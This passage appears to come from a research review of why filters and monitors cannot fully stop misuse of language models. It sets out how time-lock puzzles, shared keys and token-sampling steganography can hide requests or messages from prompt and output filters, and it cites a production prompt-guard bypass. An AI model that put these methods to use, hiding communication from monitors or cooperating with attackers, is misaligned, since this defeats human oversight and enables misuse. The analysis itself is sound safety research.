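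Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A detector of encoding cannot catch this, because none of the answers is encoded. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users. A service could also send only answers from an approved list, but this would remove most of the value of a language model.

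Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit based on computing time. Their main theorem is about filters that read prompts. It uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation that can't be split between computers. The standard puzzle takes a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

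r^(2ᵗ) mod *n*

Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who knows them can take a shortcut. With *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, squaring *r* ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time, gives 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4, and calculate 2⁴, which is also 16. When *n* and *t* are very large, the puzzle is quick to make but takes a long time to solve without the primes.

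Ball and colleagues show how to hide a time-lock puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and read the request inside, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide one. It also requires a model built to find and solve the puzzle, which they admit is contrived. They show that such a model can exist but do not show that any chat service runs one.

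They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) takes the idea of a filter weaker than its model and applies it to deployed systems, so the theorem has some practical relevance. But the theorem covers only filters that work from outside the model. A probe reads activations after the model has done the computation, so the proof doesn't rule out a successful probe.

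Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters is less relevant to encoded answers than to answers whose consequences are hard to predict, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem applies even to filters with more computing time than the model, but its proof locks the harmful content in a puzzle that would take far longer to solve than the model takes to write the answer. In the proof, only an imaginary judge of harm, which doesn't have to run as a real program, reads that content. A user without the secret primes couldn't solve the puzzle, so the answer would fail the second condition for a successful attack.

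Two of their other theorems cover cases closer to an encoded conversation. They show that no practical prompt filter can detect the hidden request if the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key and the matching secret key. Both results again require the model to cooperate. An attacker who types the key into the chat also reveals it to any filter that reads the conversation, but a customer who fine-tunes the model may be able to teach it a key beforehand.

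A similar limit applies to steganography, which hides the existence of a message as well as its content. A perfectly secure scheme makes texts with a hidden message follow exactly the same probability distribution as texts without one:

*P*(text | hidden message) = *P*(text | no hidden message)

Every possible detector of the text then has an AUC of 0.5, including one with unlimited computing power.

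Language models make this possible in principle because they usually choose each token partly at random. Suppose a model gives "train" and "bus" equal probability as the next word. Software normally chooses between them with a random bit, but it could use one bit of an encrypted message instead. Good encryption makes the message look random, so the words appear as often as they otherwise would. A recipient with the same model, earlier text and key can recover the bits from the words and decrypt the message. Ball and colleagues make their puzzles look like ordinary prompts by using a more careful version of this idea that also handles unequal probabilities.

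The match can be exact only under ideal conditions, including a random key as long as the message. With a shorter key, the message is safe only from detectors that can't break the encryption. The method also makes the text longer. If 600 characters of English contain about 900 bits of information and each token can carry two bits, hiding them takes about 450 tokens, while the plaintext takes about 128. But the method doesn't necessarily make the message less accurate, because the model doesn't have to reason in a code.

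The main obstacle for a user of a chat service is that the provider's software makes the random choices. A prompt can ask the model to hide a message in its wording, but the model then has to choose unusual words to encode it, and the guarantee no longer applies. Revankar and colleagues tested word-length codes and acrostics of this kind, and the probe usually detected them. Someone who can control the random choices directly is probably running the model on their own computer, where no provider filters the output.
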